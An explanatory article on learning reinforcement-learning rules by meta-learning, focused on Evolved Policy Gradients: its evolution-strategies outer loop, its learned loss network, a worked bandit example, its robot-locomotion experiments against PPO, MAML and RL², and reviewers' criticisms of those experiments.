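# Evolved policy gradients and learned loss functions: can agents discover their own learning rules?

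## What does it mean to learn a learning rule?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning rule uses that experience to change how the agent acts in future. Researchers have nearly always written the learning rule by hand. A smaller line of work uses a computer to search for the rule, by training many agents under many candidate rules and moving towards the candidates whose agents did best. *Evolved Policy Gradients*, published by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues in 2018, used an evolutionary search of this kind to find a loss function, the quantity a neural network is trained to minimize. DeepMind's DiscoRL followed in 2025, and some researchers now have language models write learning rules as program code.

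### States, actions, rewards

At each moment the agent observes a state, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot, and picks an action, such as a set of torques for the motors. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, perhaps the distance the robot just covered. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In modern work it is usually a neural network with parameters θ. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

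The agent aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones discounted: R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later is multiplied by about 0.37. People also choose γ. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) report in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, citing older studies, that a lower γ makes learning converge faster but can leave the agent short-sighted.

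In ordinary supervised learning, each example comes with its answer, but here nobody tells the agent which action was right. The return also depends on an environment that the agent cannot differentiate, so it cannot directly compute how a small change in θ would change the return. The standard solution is the policy gradient. The agent runs the policy, records what it did, and estimates the gradient of the expected return as the average of R ∇log π(a|s), summed over the steps of the episode. The update changes θ to make the actions just taken more likely, and the change is larger when the return was higher.

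Neural network software expects a loss to minimise, so programmers write the policy gradient update as a surrogate loss, −R log π(a|s). It is called a surrogate because its value means little on its own, and a fall in that value does not show that the agent is improving. Only the gradient at the current policy matters, since a step down that gradient is a step up the estimated return.

### Rules that people wrote

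The plain policy gradient is noisy because each action gets credit for everything that happened in the episode, including luck. Much of the history of reinforcement learning consists of finding better formulas for assigning credit.

Q-learning uses no explicit policy and instead learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Using the agent's own estimates of later returns in the target is called bootstrapping. DQN is Q-learning with a deep network as the estimator. Actor-critic methods combine policy gradients with value estimation by training a policy (the actor) with the policy gradient and replacing the raw return with a learned value estimate (the critic). The critic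 makes it possible to use the advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, discourages large policy updates. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write this as a penalty that they call a drift function. If ρ is the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, the objective is ρA minus the penalty. The penalty is (ρ − clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε))A wherever that is positive, and zero otherwise. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage A of 1, the penalty at ρ = 1.5 is 0.3, which leaves an objective of 1.2, the same as at ρ = 1.2. Raising ρ beyond 1.2 therefore gains nothing, and the gradient there is zero.

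The theory behind PPO requires only that the penalty never be negative, and that both the penalty and its slope be zero where the new policy equals the old. A great many functions satisfy this, and the clip, with its corner, is one that people thought of, tried and kept. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that human experts design the objective functions behind such algorithms, and that justifying even a small tweak to a known one takes a good deal of theory and experiment. Raymond (2025) argues in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* that hand-made losses perform less well because their designers had broad classes of task in mind, whereas any one system faces a single task.

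One could reply that the breadth of a hand-designed loss outweighs its drawbacks. As Houthooft and colleagues concede, the same PPO loss can train an agent to play Atari games or to control a robot. A learned loss has to keep this breadth or offer something that makes up for losing it.

### Two loops

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) starts by defining a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that maps experience to policy parameters. Machine learning can fit such a function. Giving it adjustable parameters φ splits the problem into two loops.

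The inner loop is ordinary training, in which an agent with parameters θ gathers experience on one task and updates θ according to the rule φ. The outer loop adjusts φ to maximise the average return that agents collect after training under φ, where the average is over tasks drawn from some task distribution. Unlike the surrogate loss, which scores the next small step, the outer objective scores the result of the whole course of learning. A rule that makes the agent wander for its first thousand steps can therefore score well on the outer objective if the wandering turns up something useful.

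After the outer loop ends, the researchers freeze φ and use it to train new agents, a stage called meta-testing. The test tasks may come from the same distribution as the training tasks or from a different one. Beck and colleagues identify two drawbacks. Meta-training uses far more data than normal training, because each data point for the outer loop is part of an agent's training run, and a rule fitted to some tasks may fit others worse. They also note that human effort is still needed, but it shifts from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and deciding what form φ may take.

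That last decision matters a great deal, and two well-known methods show what else an outer loop can learn besides a rule.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns a policy's initial parameters, θ₀. Its inner loop is the plain policy gradient, which people designed. For each sampled task, MAML runs the policy with θ₀, takes one gradient step to get θ₁, and gathers new data with θ₁. The outer loop then uses that data to adjust θ₀ so that a gradient step from it produces a better θ₁. Repeated over many tasks, this finds a θ₀ from which one or a few ordinary gradient steps improve the policy a lot. If the tasks are "run forwards" and "run backwards", a good θ₀ keeps the robot balanced, so that a small update can send it in either direction.

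RL² learns a policy that adapts through its memory. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next, and its input includes the previous action and reward. RL² does not reset the hidden state when an episode ends, so the agent's behaviour can change during meta-testing even though the network's weights stay fixed. If turning left earned nothing in the first episode, the hidden state stores that information, and the agent turns right in the second. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the weights, and this slow, inefficient process produces an agent that learns quickly.

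RL² can in principle approach the best possible behaviour for its task distribution, including the best way to explore before it has identified the task. Beck and colleagues say it faces a hard generalisation problem outside that distribution, since nothing in its training ensures that the recurrent network will respond sensibly to experience unlike any it trained on. MAML adapts using a policy gradient, so under the right conditions it can keep improving on a task it was not trained for. However, it can update only after collecting full episodes.

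Learning the rule itself is a third choice. The agent starts from random parameters instead of a prepared θ₀, and the outer loop supplies the function that turns experience into updates, often a learned loss whose gradient moves θ. Houthooft and colleagues chose this approach because they expect loss functions to transfer between quite different tasks, as hand-made ones clearly do. Raymond makes the more practical point that a loss is modular, so one can reuse it with another network, which is not possible with a set of initial weights.

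These approaches overlap. The frozen weights of RL² are a learned procedure for turning experience into behaviour, and by Beck and colleagues' definition they count as a learned algorithm as much as a learned loss does. The approaches differ in how much structure researchers leave in place and in their time scale. MAML and RL² aim to adapt within a handful of episodes, while a learned loss has to keep working over thousands of updates, as PPO does. Beck and colleagues wrote in their survey that training a recurrent network over millions of time steps was beyond the state of the art. For long training runs, researchers have therefore mostly kept gradient descent in the inner loop and learned the loss it minimizes.

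### How to train the outer loop

The outer loop needs to know which way to change φ, and there are two main ways to find out.

Evolution strategies (ES) find out by trying. Take the current φ, add random noise to make a population of variants, score each one, and move φ towards the variants that scored well. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made popular, the update is

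φ ← φ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the i-th noise vector, σ its scale, Fᵢ the score of the variant φ + σεᵢ, n the number of variants and α the step size. Salimans and colleagues test each noise vector together with its mirror image, ε and −ε, which cuts the variance, and they replace raw scores by ranks so that one freak result cannot drag the whole update. They point out that the method amounts to measuring a slope by finite differences, in randomly chosen directions.

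Evolution strategies (ES) need no derivatives. The noise in the ES estimate does not build up with the number of time steps the way a policy gradient's does, which helps when an action affects the reward only much later. ES also runs easily on many machines at once, because the workers share random seeds and exchange one number each instead of whole gradients. With 1,440 workers, Salimans and colleagues took under ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk.

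Scoring a policy takes one episode, but scoring a learning rule takes a complete training run, with a new agent trained from scratch under that variant of φ. A population of 100 variants and 1,000 outer updates would require 100,000 training runs. The scores are also noisy. Parker-Holder and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning even a perfect set-up will occasionally fail completely, so a good rule can get a bad score by chance. The number of steps that ES needs can also grow in proportion to the number of parameters in φ, though Salimans and colleagues argue that the inherent difficulty of the problem matters more than the parameter count.

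The other way is to calculate how φ affects the return. An agent's parameters after an update, the new θ, are a function of φ, so if the update is differentiable, the chain rule gives the effect of φ on the new θ. The policy gradient is used again to estimate the effect of the new θ on the return, and multiplying the two effects gives the meta-gradient. Each inner update then yields a direction for changing every parameter of φ at once, without a population. MAML trains its initial parameters this way.

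To differentiate through 10,000 updates, the computer must store or recompute the intermediate results of every update, and the product of so many derivatives tends to vanish or explode. Practitioners therefore truncate the chain of updates. They measure the agent's performance after a few updates, adjust φ, and continue training from there. This optimises performance in the near future, which is a biased proxy for performance at the end of training.

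Goldie and colleagues use both evolution and meta-gradients, but they cite a 2024 comparison by Jackson and co-workers in which evolution often found better algorithms. Both methods need a lot of computation. Goldie and colleagues mention meta-learning experiments that took thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for training neural networks). Because meta-training is so demanding, they discover each rule in a single run, which they describe as standard procedure in the literature. They then train many agents under the finished rule, so the published error bars usually show how much those agents differ, but not how different the rule might have been if the search had started from another random seed.

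### A worked example

The smallest case that has both loops is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. The state never changes. The agent has one parameter θ and pulls arm A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ = 0, so p = 0.5. Arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0.

Let the learned loss be −φ r log π(a), where φ is the only parameter the outer loop can change, and let the inner step size be 1. At φ = 1, this is the ordinary surrogate loss. Suppose the agent pulls A and receives a reward of 1. The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5, so one gradient step takes θ from 0 to 0.5φ. With φ = 1, θ becomes 0.5 and p rises to 0.622. Since A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, the updated agent's expected return is p.

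Now the outer loop wants the slope of that 0.622 with respect to φ. ES tries a mirrored pair, φ = 1.5 and φ = 0.5, and trains an agent under each:

| φ | θ after the update | p, the new expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.622 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.679 |

The difference between the outer two returns, divided by the distance between the two values of φ, is (0.679 − 0.562)/1 = 0.117. The meta-gradient gets there by the chain rule. The new θ changes by 0.5 per unit of φ; p changes by p(1 − p) = 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235 per unit of θ; the product is 0.1175. So the two methods agree, to within the small error that comes from taking a finite step. Both say: raise φ. (Had the agent pulled B it would have earned nothing and learned nothing, so averaged over both first pulls the slope is half as large.)

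In this toy example, φ acts only as a learning rate. A realistic learned loss has thousands of parameters and can take far more than the last reward as input, but the calculation has the same structure.

A small change to the machine demonstrates truncation bias. Let A pay 1 with probability 0.6 and B pay 1 with probability 0.4. Judged after a single update, a larger φ is always better. The expected chance of choosing the better arm is 0.512 at φ = 1 and 0.550 at φ = 20. But at φ = 20, the agent almost always chooses whichever arm gave the first payment. In 40% of cases that is B, and the agent then tries A less than once in 20,000 pulls. With a small φ, the agent's preferences change slowly, and given enough pulls it nearly always ends on A. An outer loop that looks one update ahead would increase φ without limit and find a rule that settles on the wrong arm 40% of the time. One that waited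 for the end of training would find a rule that learns slowly but more reliably, though it would have to run all those pulls for every value of φ it tried.

### Before 2018

The idea of learning a learning rule is older than the hardware that made it practical. Raymond traces the meta-learning of neural networks' learning rules to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, with further work by Schmidhuber in 1992 and by Bengio and colleagues in 1994. Rechenberg and Schwefel had developed evolution strategies in the 1970s for other purposes. In reinforcement learning, Niekum and colleagues evolved reward functions in 2010. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2021), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, describe that work as genetic programming, which breeds small programs by mutating and recombining them, using the PushGP system. Evolving a reward function is only part of the way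 to evolving a learning rule, because it changes what the agent's updates aim at but leaves the human-written update formula unchanged. Most of the literature on meta-reinforcement learning dates from after 2016. RL² appeared in 2016 and MAML in 2017, the same year Salimans and colleagues showed that evolution strategies could run on more than a thousand processors at once.

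## How does Evolved Policy Gradients work?

In Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG), an agent learns by gradient descent, as it would under PPO, but a neural network computes the loss. Evolution strategies (ES) adjust that network's weights, φ. Houthooft and colleagues at OpenAI, UC Berkeley and MIT tested the method on simulated robots.

### Two objectives

The inner loop minimises the learned loss on one task:

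θ* = arg min over θ of E[L_φ(π_θ, τ)]

Here τ is the experience that the agent records while acting with its policy π_θ. The outer loop looks for the φ whose trained agents earn the highest return R, averaged over tasks:

φ* = arg max over φ of E[R(π_θ*)]

The return does not appear in the inner objective, and φ affects the outer one only through θ*, the parameters that training produced.

The "arg min" is an idealisation, because in the experiments an agent stops after 128 to 512 updates, whether or not the loss has reached a minimum. The search therefore favours losses whose first few hundred updates lead to a good policy, and does not test what further updates would do to the agent.

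An agent cannot differentiate the return directly, even with respect to its policy's parameters. In EPG, the loss parameters φ affect the return through hundreds of policy updates, each using data that depends on earlier updates. Houthooft and colleagues therefore used evolution strategies (ES), which require only the returns of trained agents.

The alternative to ES would be a meta-gradient, but Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, call backpropagation through an entire long inner loop infeasible. Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, did get a gradient for a learned loss by using a critic, a neural network whose estimate of the return is differentiable. They computed how that estimate changes after the policy takes one gradient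 step on the learned loss. This captures only the loss's short-term effect, whereas ES scores the whole training run, and their results got worse when they tried five steps instead of one. Researchers still use relatives of ES for long horizons, as in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026), which trains neural networks to act as optimisers.

### The algorithm

In outline, meta-training runs like this:

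```
repeat for E epochs:
    draw V random noise vectors, each as long as φ
    for each of W workers, in parallel:
        take one noise vector ε          (W/V workers share each vector)
        draw a random task
        start a random policy θ and a buffer of N empty steps
        for t = 1 to U:
            act with the policy
            store the state, action, reward and end-of-episode flag
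            if t is a multiple of M:
                compute the loss with weights φ + σε on the last M steps
                update θ and the loss's memory by gradient descent
        run the final policy three times and return the mean score
    average the scores of the workers that shared a noise vector
    replace the V averages by their ranks, F
    φ ← φ + δ · (1/Vσ) · Σ F ε
```

To learn one loss, Houthooft and colleagues used 64 noise vectors and ran 256 workers for 5,000 epochs, training 1.28 million agents from scratch. In the hopper task, for example, each agent controls a one-legged robot using a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The agent acts for 64 steps, and the program shuffles those steps into two batches of 32 and takes one gradient step on each. Training ends after 128 rounds, which give the agent 8,192 steps of experience and 256 gradient steps.

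Both the inner and outer loops use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The inner step size stays at 0.001. In the outer loop, the step size falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over the first 2,000 epochs, momentum is off, and a small penalty keeps φ from growing. Each worker also rescales its observations, actions and rewards by their running mean and standard deviation.

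The workers run in parallel, but the epochs must run one after another because each starts from the φ that the previous one produced. For one family of tasks, reaching with a jointed arm, Houthooft and colleagues put the number of steps at about 196 million per worker. That is about 50 billion steps across 256 workers.

Meta-testing runs the inner loop on the same schedule, with the finished φ.

### Several tasks for each noise vector

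With 256 workers and 64 noise vectors, four workers test each perturbed loss, each on its own random task. Tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a hopper with a light body and good grip may get far under almost any sensible loss. If each loss were tested on only one task, ES could favor a loss just because its task was easy.

Suppose that chance shifts an agent's return by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 400, and that one loss yields a true average return 200 higher than another. If each loss is tested on one task, the worse loss scores higher 36% of the time. With four tasks each, this falls to 24%.

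The averaging uses up workers. If each of the 256 workers tried a different noise vector on one task, the search would explore four times as many directions. Luck would still average out, because the ES update sums over all the vectors. Houthooft and colleagues explain their grouping but do not report comparing the two ways of dividing the work.

### Inside the loss network

EPG's network takes in more than the plain policy gradient loss does. For each of the last M steps, its inputs are:

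- the state, the action, and a flag for whether the episode ended;
- the policy's current output for that state, which for these robots is a bell curve over possible actions, with a mean that the policy network computes and a spread that the agent also learns;
- a context vector, which condenses the last N steps;
- the contents of a small memory.

Two dense layers turn these inputs into one number, the loss for that step. The recorded states, actions and flags do not change with θ, so the gradient reaches θ through the policy's output. The slope of the loss gives a direction in which to move the mean and the spread, and backpropagation through the policy converts that direction into changes to θ. As with the surrogate loss, the update depends only on this slope.

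The context vector comes from temporal convolutions. A convolution slides a small filter along the record of past steps and computes the same weighted sum at each position, so it can detect a pattern, such as a stumble, wherever it occurs. The buffer holds the last 512 or 1,024 steps. Filters in the first layer span 8 steps and move 7 at a time, and those in the second span 4 positions and move 2 at a time. Each layer has ten filters. For a 512-step buffer without padding, this leaves 35 positions with ten numbers each, and a final layer compresses those 350 numbers into 32. That final layer has 11,200 weights, compared with 4,096 between the policy's two hidden layers. The dense part has only 16 hidden units.

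Houthooft and colleagues intended the history to let the loss favour extended behaviours such as exploration, which no single step reveals. They also intended it to allow a form of system identification. For example, a robot's recent hops contain information about how heavy it is, and the loss can scale its gradients to suit. When they measured how strongly a trained loss depended on each input, the current step mattered most, but the rest of the buffer also had an effect, including steps later than the one being evaluated. The loss can therefore credit an action for what followed it.

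The buffer is short compared with a training run. In the arm-reaching tasks an agent acts for 65,536 steps, so even a 1,024-step buffer holds less than 2% of its experience. The memory unit, a layer of 32 units, may help compensate. Its input is always a vector of ones, so its output depends only on its own weights. Gradient descent on the learned loss changes both those weights and θ at every inner update.

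It may seem odd that a loss can store information by being minimised, but a small example shows how. Let m be one value in the memory and v the robot's forward speed, and suppose that the evolved loss contains the term −mv. The slope of that term with respect to m is −v, so a gradient step of size δ adds δv to m. After many updates, m holds a running total of the robot's speed, and the loss takes m as an input from then on. ES settles what kind of information goes into the memory, because it chooses φ, and gradient descent fills in the content during each agent's training. (The real unit has a squashing function and Adam rescales the steps, so the total would not be this tidy.)

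### When rewards are among the inputs

By default, the loss network does not take rewards as input. A walking robot's speed can be read from its states, and if every task in the family rewards forward motion, evolution can build a preference for forward motion into φ. The outer loop always uses rewards, because ES ranks the losses by return, so an agent that learns without rewards at meta-testing still relies on a loss shaped by an enormous number of rewarded episodes.

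This stops working when tasks look alike but reward opposite behaviours. In the DirectionalHopper family, some tasks reward hopping forwards and others hopping backwards, and nothing in the robot's body or surroundings shows which direction is rewarded. For such families, Houthooft and colleagues add the reward at each step to the inputs of both the convolutions and the dense layers. They note that one could add any other available signal in the same way, such as the current time step number.

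| Task family | What varies between tasks | Steps per update (M) | Updates | Total steps (U) | Rewards as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomHopper (one leg) | gravity, friction, body mass, link thickness | 64 | 128 | 8,192 | no |
| RandomWalker (two legs) | the same | 128 | 256 | 32,768 | no |
| RandomReacher (jointed arm) | link lengths | 128 | 512 | 65,536 | no |
| Fetch (robot arm) | target location | 32 | 256 | 8,192 | no |
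| DirectionalHopper | rewarded direction | 64 | 128 | 8,192 | yes |
| DirectionalHalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | rewarded direction | 32 | 256 | 8,192 | yes |
| GoalAnt (four legs) | target location, starting rotation | 32 | 512 | 16,384 | yes |

In RandomReacher and Fetch, the loss receives the target's location, which identifies the task as well as a reward would. Houthooft and colleagues describe GoalAnt inconsistently. In the main text they include the goal's location in the loss inputs, but in the appendix they hide it and supply only a reward equal to the ant's speed towards the goal. This matters because an ant whose loss receives the coordinates has much less to find out by exploring.

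### Starting from PPO

At the beginning of meta-training φ is random, and so are the directions in which the loss pushes a policy. If the agents under all 64 perturbed losses learn nothing, their ranks are mostly luck and ES has no slope to follow. Houthooft and colleagues get round this by mixing in a loss that already works:

L = (1 − α)L_φ + αL_PPO

The weight α on the PPO loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of the 5,000 epochs. At α = 1, φ has no influence on the agents, and by epoch 250 PPO and L_φ have equal weight. Because the PPO term helps the agents learn something, ES can detect which perturbations of φ make them learn a little more. As the PPO term shrinks, ES favors losses that can train an agent with less help from it. From epoch 500 on, and at meta-testing, the agents train on L_φ alone.

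EPG does not discover a learning rule from scratch, because PPO, a human-designed rule that uses rewards, helps train the agents for the first tenth of the search. This is true even in families where the finished loss takes no rewards as input. Since the learned loss has to work alongside PPO at first, the search probably begins among losses that broadly agree with PPO. Houthooft and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.5 between the gradients of their finished losses and those of PPO. The early guidance could explain this correlation, but it could also arise without guidance, because two rules that both raise the return have to move the policy in somewhat similar directions.

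Meta-training with α at 0 from the first epoch would help separate the two explanations. A reviewer asked for this experiment before publication, according to the reports NIPS (2018) released, but the published paper does not include it.

### Why learn a loss and not a policy?

Besides the hope of transfer, OpenAI's announcement motivated EPG more informally with the example of someone trying a violin for the first time. Even without a teacher, a beginner can hear whether the sound is improving, thanks to experience with other skills and to biological evolution. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent starts without this sense of progress and depends entirely on external rewards. EPG tries to provide that sense through φ, while the agent still has to learn the skill.

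OpenAI also objected that recurrent policies such as RL²'s tend to overfit, and that a learned initialisation such as MAML's has limited power to express how an agent should explore. A learned loss, by contrast, can keep shaping exploration throughout training. Hand-designed methods usually encourage exploration with an extra reward for novelty or a term that keeps the policy random, and Houthooft and colleagues hoped that selection on the final return would make such additions unnecessary. In a variant called EPG+I, ES evolves the policy's starting parameters along with the loss parameters φ.

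A learned loss is also more general than the evolved reward functions that came before it. Kirsch and colleagues show that if the gradient of the loss is an ordinary policy gradient computed from learned rewards, learning the loss amounts to learning those rewards. A free-form loss can also change the gradient formula, including how far back it assigns credit and how large each update is.

The hope for transfer depends on keeping the learning rule separate from the skill. Kirsch and colleagues argue that an outer loop that cannot alter the policy directly has to learn how to train it, and that this makes overfitting harder. EPG only partly separates the two, because its loss network takes both the raw state and the policy's output as inputs. φ could therefore encode a preferred action for each state and penalise the policy for its distance from that action. Such a loss would effectively contain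 a policy, and new agents would learn familiar tasks very quickly by copying it. Kirsch and colleagues left the state out of their own loss's inputs.

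## What did the Evolved Policy Gradients experiments show?

For each of the seven task families, Houthooft and colleagues evolved a loss, froze it, and used it to train new agents from random starting policies. They trained other agents on the same tasks with PPO, and on two of the families they also compared EPG with MAML and RL². Each learning curve in the paper is the mean of 20 training runs, with a shaded band for the middle half. The runs are short, from 8,192 steps on RandomHopper (128 updates of 64 steps) to 65,536 on RandomReacher. The paper has no table of final scores, so readers can see which method was ahead but have to estimate the size of the gap from the curves.

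### Beating PPO without rewards

On RandomHopper, RandomWalker, RandomReacher and Fetch, agents trained with the evolved loss learned faster than PPO agents and reached higher returns. The PPO agents received rewards throughout, while the EPG agents received none.

The evolved loss can train agents without rewards in these four task families because the observations already show what a good agent should do. Houthooft and colleagues suggest that one could evolve the loss in a simulator, where rewards are easy to compute, and then use it to train a real robot that cannot measure them, but they did not try this.

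EPG's lead over PPO depends partly on how much experience the agents get. PPO estimates its gradient from a batch of recent steps, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. In an early preprint, Houthooft and colleagues say they tuned PPO slightly and warn that it has trouble with small batches. Agents in that version collected 128 steps between updates. In the published experiments, agents in five of the seven task families collect only 64 or 32. Evolution fitted the learned loss to exactly this schedule. The curves show that EPG does better over a short run with frequent updates, but they don't show whether PPO would catch up later. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues gave each of their test agents a million steps, about 122 times as many as agents got in RandomHopper.

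An experiment in the preprint's appendix removed the resets that PPO also relies on, which normally put the robot back at its starting point when an episode ends. In this version of GoalAnt, the ant carried on from wherever it was and went back to the start only after reaching its target. Ants trained with a loss evolved for this setting learned to reach the target several times in one run. PPO's return stayed close to zero because its ants tended to get stuck in positions they could not leave. Houthooft and colleagues infer that the evolved loss guides ants away from such positions. Selection on the final return should favour such a loss, since an ant that gets stuck early scores badly at the end.

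In the same appendix, Houthooft and colleagues test whether a single search might have been lucky by repeating meta-training with five random seeds on several environments. They conclude that evolution reliably finds a good loss. The supporting curves plot agents' returns under perturbed losses during meta-training. They do not show how much results would vary if the five finished losses were used to train new agents.

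### Finding out which way to go

In the directional families, the loss does receive rewards, and an agent has to find out which behaviour earns them. On DirectionalHopper, most PPO agents stopped improving, while the EPG agents tried both directions and eventually hopped the right way. When a task rewarded hopping backwards, the return fell sharply at first because the agent tried hopping forwards before it reversed. On GoalAnt, the ants set off in several directions, sometimes directly away from the target, then settled on the correct quadrant and finally on the correct heading.

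In individual runs on both DirectionalHalfCheetah and GoalAnt, the agent builds up speed in some direction. If that direction is wrong, the loss gives a counter signal, and the agent turns round and builds up speed again. DirectionalHalfCheetah has only two directions, so this need not be sophisticated exploration. The agent could go one way and reverse if the reward is negative. GoalAnt requires more than this because a target can lie at many different angles.

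In the early preprint, the forward-and-backward hoppers trained on an equal mixture of the learned loss and the PPO loss. PPO alone mostly stalled on these tasks, so the learned loss must have contributed something, but the preprint's curves do not show how well it would have worked alone. In the published paper, Houthooft and colleagues attribute the exploration to agents trained with the learned loss.

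"Evolved Policy Gradients" also measures how far each update shifts the policy on the random Hopper tasks. An evolved loss tends to produce smaller shifts than a random one, though it occasionally causes a sudden jump. The evolved loss therefore keeps most shifts small without a built-in term like PPO's clip, though the PPO guidance early in the search may have helped.

On DirectionalHalfCheetah, EPG, MAML and RL² all reached similarly high returns after 8,000 steps (the MAML figures come from the original MAML paper). RL² got there almost at once because its recurrent network is already trained to run and only has to identify the direction, which takes very little experience. An EPG agent starts from random parameters, so it has to learn to run as well. Matching the other methods within 8,000 steps is a good result for the learned loss, but RL² would be the better choice for a robot needed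 only for this family of tasks.

### The GoalAnt test

Houthooft and colleagues tested transfer with the four-legged ant. During meta-training, they placed every target on the positive x-axis, to the ant's right. They then froze the loss and used it to train ants with random initial policies to reach targets on the negative x-axis. They used the same split to meta-train and meta-test RL² and MAML. PPO has no meta-training, so the two directions are equally hard for it.

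All three methods did well on new targets to the right. RL² was extremely fast. EPG trained an ant from scratch in 8,192 steps and matched RL²'s final performance. MAML reached about the same level after one gradient step on 8,000 steps of data.

With the targets on the left, the three methods separated:

- The RL² ant kept walking right. It walked more slowly than before, which Houthooft and colleagues take as a sign that the network registered the unexpected rewards, but it did not turn round.
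- After one update, the MAML ant also walked right, at about its usual speed. Over ten updates, each on a fresh batch of 8,000 steps, its return did improve, but far more slowly than EPG's. Those ten updates used 80,000 steps.
- The ants trained with the evolved loss quickly learned to walk left.

MAML can recover because its inner loop is an ordinary policy gradient, which works for any direction. It recovers slowly because its starting parameters describe an ant that is already good at walking right. Part of EPG's advantage in this test is therefore that each new agent starts from scratch, as a PPO agent does, and has no such habit to unlearn.

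The rest depends on what the loss received, and the paper's main text and appendix disagree about that. If the appendix is right, the loss received the reward but not the target's location, so it could respond to the positive reward an ant gets for moving left. In that case, the loss carried over a way of using rewards, which PPO's loss also has. If the loss had instead received the target's coordinates, the test would have shown that it could extrapolate to negative coordinates that never occurred in meta-training.

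Including the reward as an input did not guarantee success. If every training target lay to the right, evolution could have encoded "move right" in φ and ignored the reward. The frozen loss evidently did not work that way. One possible reason is the early guidance from PPO, whose loss always depends on rewards. Another is the layout of the training tasks, which OpenAI's announcement describes as having targets scattered over the right half of an arena. If so, the direction varied between tasks, and the loss needed the reward to tell them apart.

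GoalAnt also randomises the ant's initial rotation, according to the appendix. An ant that starts out facing backwards has to walk to its own left to reach a target on the right of the arena. If the transfer test kept this feature, the loss had already trained ants to walk in every direction relative to their bodies, and only the link between reward and position in the arena was new. Houthooft and colleagues call the generalisation "rudimentary", which seems fair.

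### What the reviewers objected to

NIPS (2018) accepted the paper and published four reviews of it. The reviewers liked the idea, and one thought it original enough to prompt further work even though EPG did not clearly outperform other methods. Their objections were about what conclusions the experiments can support.

The most concrete objection, raised by the second reviewer, is that the comparison with PPO leaves out the time spent evolving the loss. The reviewer asked how PPO would do with the same computing budget. In the preprint, Houthooft and colleagues acknowledge the large computational demands and name efficiency as a direction for future work, but they do not run that comparison. The roughly 50 billion steps used to evolve the RandomReacher loss equal about 766,000 complete PPO runs of 65,536 steps each. If the evolved loss cut every later run by half, it would have to train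 around 1.5 million agents to save as many steps as were used to evolve it. A researcher with that budget could use a small part of it to tune PPO's step size and batch size for the same family of tasks, which would make a much stronger baseline than a slightly tuned PPO. The extra computation matters less in robotics, where simulator steps are easy to generate and real-world rewards are hard to obtain.

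Kirsch and colleagues later found out what happens on a smaller budget. They gave EPG one billion steps, about 80 times what their own method used, and asked it for a loss that could train agents on two quite different machines. HalfCheetah and Hopper are the standard versions of the two-legged runner and the one-legged robot, and LunarLander is a simulated spacecraft that has to land. The average returns of the trained agents were:

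| Rule | HalfCheetah | Hopper | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG, evolved on HalfCheetah and Hopper | −571 | 20 | −540 |
| EPG, evolved on LunarLander and HalfCheetah | −701 | 8 | −707 |
| PPO | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |

EPG failed even on the robots it had trained on. Kirsch and colleagues, who invented a competing method, conclude that a billion steps are not enough for EPG to find a good loss. This result concerns efficiency and does not contradict the original experiments. Houthooft and colleagues used at least six times as many steps on RandomHopper and about fifty times as many on RandomReacher, and they trained each loss for only one kind of robot. The retest also can't show whether EPG's losses transfer to new robots, because the loss it tested couldn't train agents even on familiar ones.

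Two reviewers asked for ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. The first asked for a search without PPO guidance and suggested replacing the whole network with something much simpler, a sum of learned rewards with an adjustable discount. The second found the loss network complicated and wanted to know what the memory and the context vector were for. The published paper contains none of these experiments. The closest evidence it offers is a measurement of how strongly the loss responds to each input. This showed that the loss uses older steps, but agents might learn just as well without them.

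The third reviewer thought the tasks too simple to suggest that the method would work on real problems, such as moving a robot from simulation to the physical world, and the fourth was also unsure whether it would work on real robots. In the preprint's discussion, Houthooft and colleagues in effect reply that success on these tasks is "non-trivial" and a proof of concept, and that harder tasks will require a more efficient method.

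The third reviewer also doubted whether the "loss" was a loss in the usual sense. It is a neural network with many parameters, and the agent still uses it during meta-testing, so it might have stored the reward function. The agents would then need no external reward because they would already have a copy, and EPG would be less novel than it looked, because reusing a pretrained reward model is a well-studied technique.

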